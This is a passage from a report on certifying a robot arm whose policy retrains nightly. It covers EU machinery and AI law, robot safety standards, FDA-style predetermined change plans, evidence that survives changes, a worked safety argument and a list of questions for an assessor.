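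The dispute affects a frozen camera network that detects people, but not the bench arm's policy, which keeps changing. If a supplier sells that network as part of a separate protective device, the device's maker will probably need a notified body on either reading. Devices that detect people are on a second list, where the maker can self-declare only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), such standards for AI don't exist yet. The dispute matters most for a frozen detector that the arm's maker builds in and doesn't sell separately, since on the narrower reading the maker can assess it alone.

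Industry associations feared that people would interpret the rules differently, so in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) they asked for outside assessment of AI to begin at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the Regulation settles the topic. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, opposed the delay. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group was still receiving progress reports on drafts of the guide. Until the guide settles the question, a maker with a frozen safety network should get a notified body's view before finishing the design.

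### What the law requires of a machine that learns

Some duties in Annex III apply to every machine with self-evolving behaviour, even if a separate filter handles safety. The control system must not let the machine perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards foreseeable from how the machine will evolve.

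The movement space is easy to write as a formula, for example one that defines a region the gripper never leaves and a speed it never exceeds. The task space is harder to define, and the best way is probably a fixed list of permitted objects and actions.

Annex III also prohibits changes to settings or rules during learning if they could lead to a hazardous situation. For the bench arm, this supports preventing the nightly job from changing the filter's code and constants. The machine must record evidence of changes to its software and be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely.

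A log must cover each version of the safety software for five years after its upload, and data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems must be available for a year. If the filter makes 100 decisions a second for 20 hours a day and each record takes 100 bytes, a year of data takes up about 260 GB, which fits on one disk. Camera images would take far more space. If the nightly policy counts as safety software, the five-year log will contain more than 1,800 versions. In its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), CECIMO objects that the version log and the software protection rules lack harmonised standards, which it didn't expect before late 2026.

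None of these duties requires a mathematical proof. The Regulation specifies the required result, and the maker must show that the machine achieves it. For the movement space, a proof about a fixed filter is strong evidence.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the Machinery Regulation's starting date. For robots, its main effect is that the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

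Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this as a two-year gap in which no binding rules on matters such as data governance apply to AI safety functions in machines. Moving machinery out of the AI Act is only part of the cause, because the omnibus also postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its rules at the same time as those products. Annex III's existing limits on self-evolving machines apply from January 2027 in any case.

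### What the robot standards require

A machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing such standards under the new Regulation, so an assessor should check the current list before relying on a standard.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers safety functions such as protective stops, speed limits and the separation distance used for the bench arm. For the standard's purposes, a learned policy that only chooses movements within those limits is much like any other program the robot runs.

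ISO 13849-1 is harder to apply if a neural network performs the safety function itself. The standard requires developers to write a software specification, derive the design and code from it, and test each stage against the one before. No single weight in a network corresponds to the requirement "detect a crouching person", so a reviewer can't trace that requirement through the design. The standard's performance levels don't solve this either, because they rely on data about a circuit's components, which don't show how often a working camera system will miss someone in dark clothes.

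Neither standard requires a formal proof. For embedded software at the highest performance level, ISO 13849-1 refers to IEC 61508-3, the general standard for safety software. That standard recommends formal proof at the corresponding level, but developers can justify other techniques. At every safety level except the lowest, it also advises against software that reconfigures itself while running, which is another reason to keep learning out of the safety function.

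ISO and IEC are drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, on AI in safety-related systems. It follows their 2024 technical report TR 5469, which classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how well existing safety standards can cover the technology. Under this scheme, a network that decides when to brake needs much more scrutiny than a policy that a separate filter prevents from affecting safety. No one can yet certify a robot against either document, because TR 5469 contains only guidance and TS 22440 is still a draft.

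Robots that have to balance, such as humanoids, still lack a dedicated standard. ISO approved the project to write one, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025, with publication planned for about May 2028. People sometimes mistake the approval date for the publication date. Until the standard is published, a certificate of compliance with it can't be genuine. A maker can apply parts of the existing standards, but has to show separately that the robot can reach a stable state before it stops.

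### Approving future changes in advance

American medical device law offers a model for approving a product that will change. Since December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

According to the FDA's guidance, a plan for changing AI software has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, and testing and releasing each version, including the criteria it must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The maker can't release a version under the plan if it fails its criteria. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

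For the bench arm, such a plan could permit nightly retraining on the arm's own logs, provided the five objects, the speed limits and the fixed filter stay the same. It would state the tests for each version and what happens if a version fails. The plan would not cover a new gripper. A plan that said only "The policy may improve with experience" would be too vague, because nobody could test in advance what it permits.

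The Machinery Regulation has a looser equivalent. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the maker didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Someone who makes such a modification generally takes on the maker's duties, including a new conformity assessment. Planned retraining therefore doesn't trigger these duties by itself. But unless a notified body must assess the robot, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. A buyer can close this gap by requiring a written, FDA-style change plan in the contract.

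### What survives a change

The company has to work out which of its evidence still applies after a change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each safety claim to the model and results that support it. When a change occurs, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and plan a new proof, simulation or manual review for those that are no longer valid. The paper applies only the framework's design stage, to a robot that inspects a nuclear store, so it doesn't test how well the framework handles updates.

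The table applies the idea to the bench arm, with a fixed filter and a learned policy.

| Change | Evidence that survives | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | The filter's proof, brake tests and sensor tests | Success tests, monitor calibration, and any proof about the network unless the new weights lie in a certified region |
| Camera or other sensor | Brake tests, and the filter's proof if the new errors and delays stay within its limits | Measurements of error, delay and blind spots, then tests of the policy with the new images |
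| Gripper | Evidence on walking speed, and sensor tests if the gripper doesn't block the view | Brake tests with the heaviest load, the arm's reach, injury severity, and what happens to a held object when power fails |
| Floor | Brake tests for an arm bolted to a bench | Tests of pressure mats and of reflections in the camera, and for a mobile robot all stopping tests |
| Monitor | The filter's proof, if the filter doesn't use the monitor | Calibration, missed failures, and whether alarms come early enough |
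| Improvement procedure | The filter's proof, if the new procedure can't alter the filter | File permissions, the rule for accepting updates, and a test of that rule by an outside evaluator |

A mobile robot brakes through its wheels, so its braking distance depends heavily on the floor. If the friction coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the shortest possible braking distance from 1 m/s triples from about 9 to 26 cm.

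The category "uncertain" is useful because it keeps a company from deciding too early whether to keep or discard a claim. Suppose the new gripper is 1 kg heavier, and nobody knows yet whether the arm can still brake at the 1.5 m/s² that the proof assumes. If the arm brakes at 1.7 m/s² in tests, the claim is valid again and the engineers don't have to repeat the proof. If it brakes at only 1.4 m/s², they have to repair the brakes or lower the limits.

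Identifying what has changed in a robot takes more than a version number for its weights. Zhou and colleagues describe each generation of a robot by its learned weights, the code and memory around them, its improvement procedure and its stored experience. They include an outside training server if the improvement procedure calls on it and the server writes changes into the robot. An edit to the labelling script on the bench arm's training server therefore belongs in the change log, even if the weights haven't changed yet.

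The outside evaluator's tests may also change. Zhou and colleagues point out that scores from before and after such a change no longer measure the same thing. The company can rerun the old versions on the new tests, or compare all versions on a fixed subset of the tests.

### A safety argument for the bench arm

A safety argument links a claim to its evidence and includes the other conditions that must hold. The main claim here is that during the next shift the arm will be stationary before it touches anyone, whichever policy version is running. This claim depends on five smaller ones.

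| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter always leaves the arm enough room to stop | A checked proof, tests of the installed code with dangerous commands, and a circuit with the required performance level | The arm reacts within 0.1 s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more | A test stop before each shift and a timer on every control step |
| The measured gap is at most 15 cm too large | Approaches recorded with a separate measuring system, and a pressure mat as a second sensor | The mat covers every way to reach the arm | An alarm if the mat registers weight where the camera reports nobody |
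| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Speeds logged at this bench | People don't move faster around the new version | Braking and an incident report after any faster approach |
| Retraining can't change the filter | A separate computer and no write permission | Nobody bypasses the permissions | A checksum comparison before each release |
| The stopped arm is safe | A hazard review of the five permitted objects, and a gripper that holds them without power | Nobody leans on the arm or gives it other objects | Near-miss reports and a weight check on each object |

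With these numbers, the filter allows about 0.51 m/s at a measured gap of 1 m. The arm can use a new version in the morning without a new collision proof, but the company still tests how well that version delivers cups.

The test stop before the shift can still keep the arm switched off. An arm moving at 1 m/s stops within 43 cm if it meets the assumptions. If it takes 46 cm, the brakes are slowing it at only about 1.4 m/s², so the first claim is invalid, and going back to the previous day's weights won't restore it.

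The claim about the measured gap is probably the weakest, because recorded approaches can't show that large errors are rare enough. The argument therefore depends on the mat, and the filter has to use the shorter of the two distances. If the company removes the mat because it keeps stopping the arm for trolleys, the assessor should withdraw approval until another independent sensor replaces it.

### Questions for the assessor

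1. Which version will run tomorrow, and which version did each piece of evidence test? The answer should cover the code, the settings and the training procedure as well as the weights.
2. What prevents an injury if the policy commands full speed towards a person? Ask to see this with a dummy, using the installed filter.
3. Who measured each number in the proof, on which arm, and when? A braking rate from a brochure doesn't show how worn the brakes are.
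4. Which files can the training job change? An engineer should try to overwrite the filter's settings from the training account and fail.
5. What did the last rejected update get wrong? If the company hasn't rejected any in a year of nightly retraining, ask it to put a deliberately bad version through the check.
6. Which near misses broke no rule? They may reveal a hazard that the specification leaves out.
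7. Who can keep the arm switched off in the morning, and have they ever done so? If that person also has to meet the day's delivery target, somebody else should make the decision.
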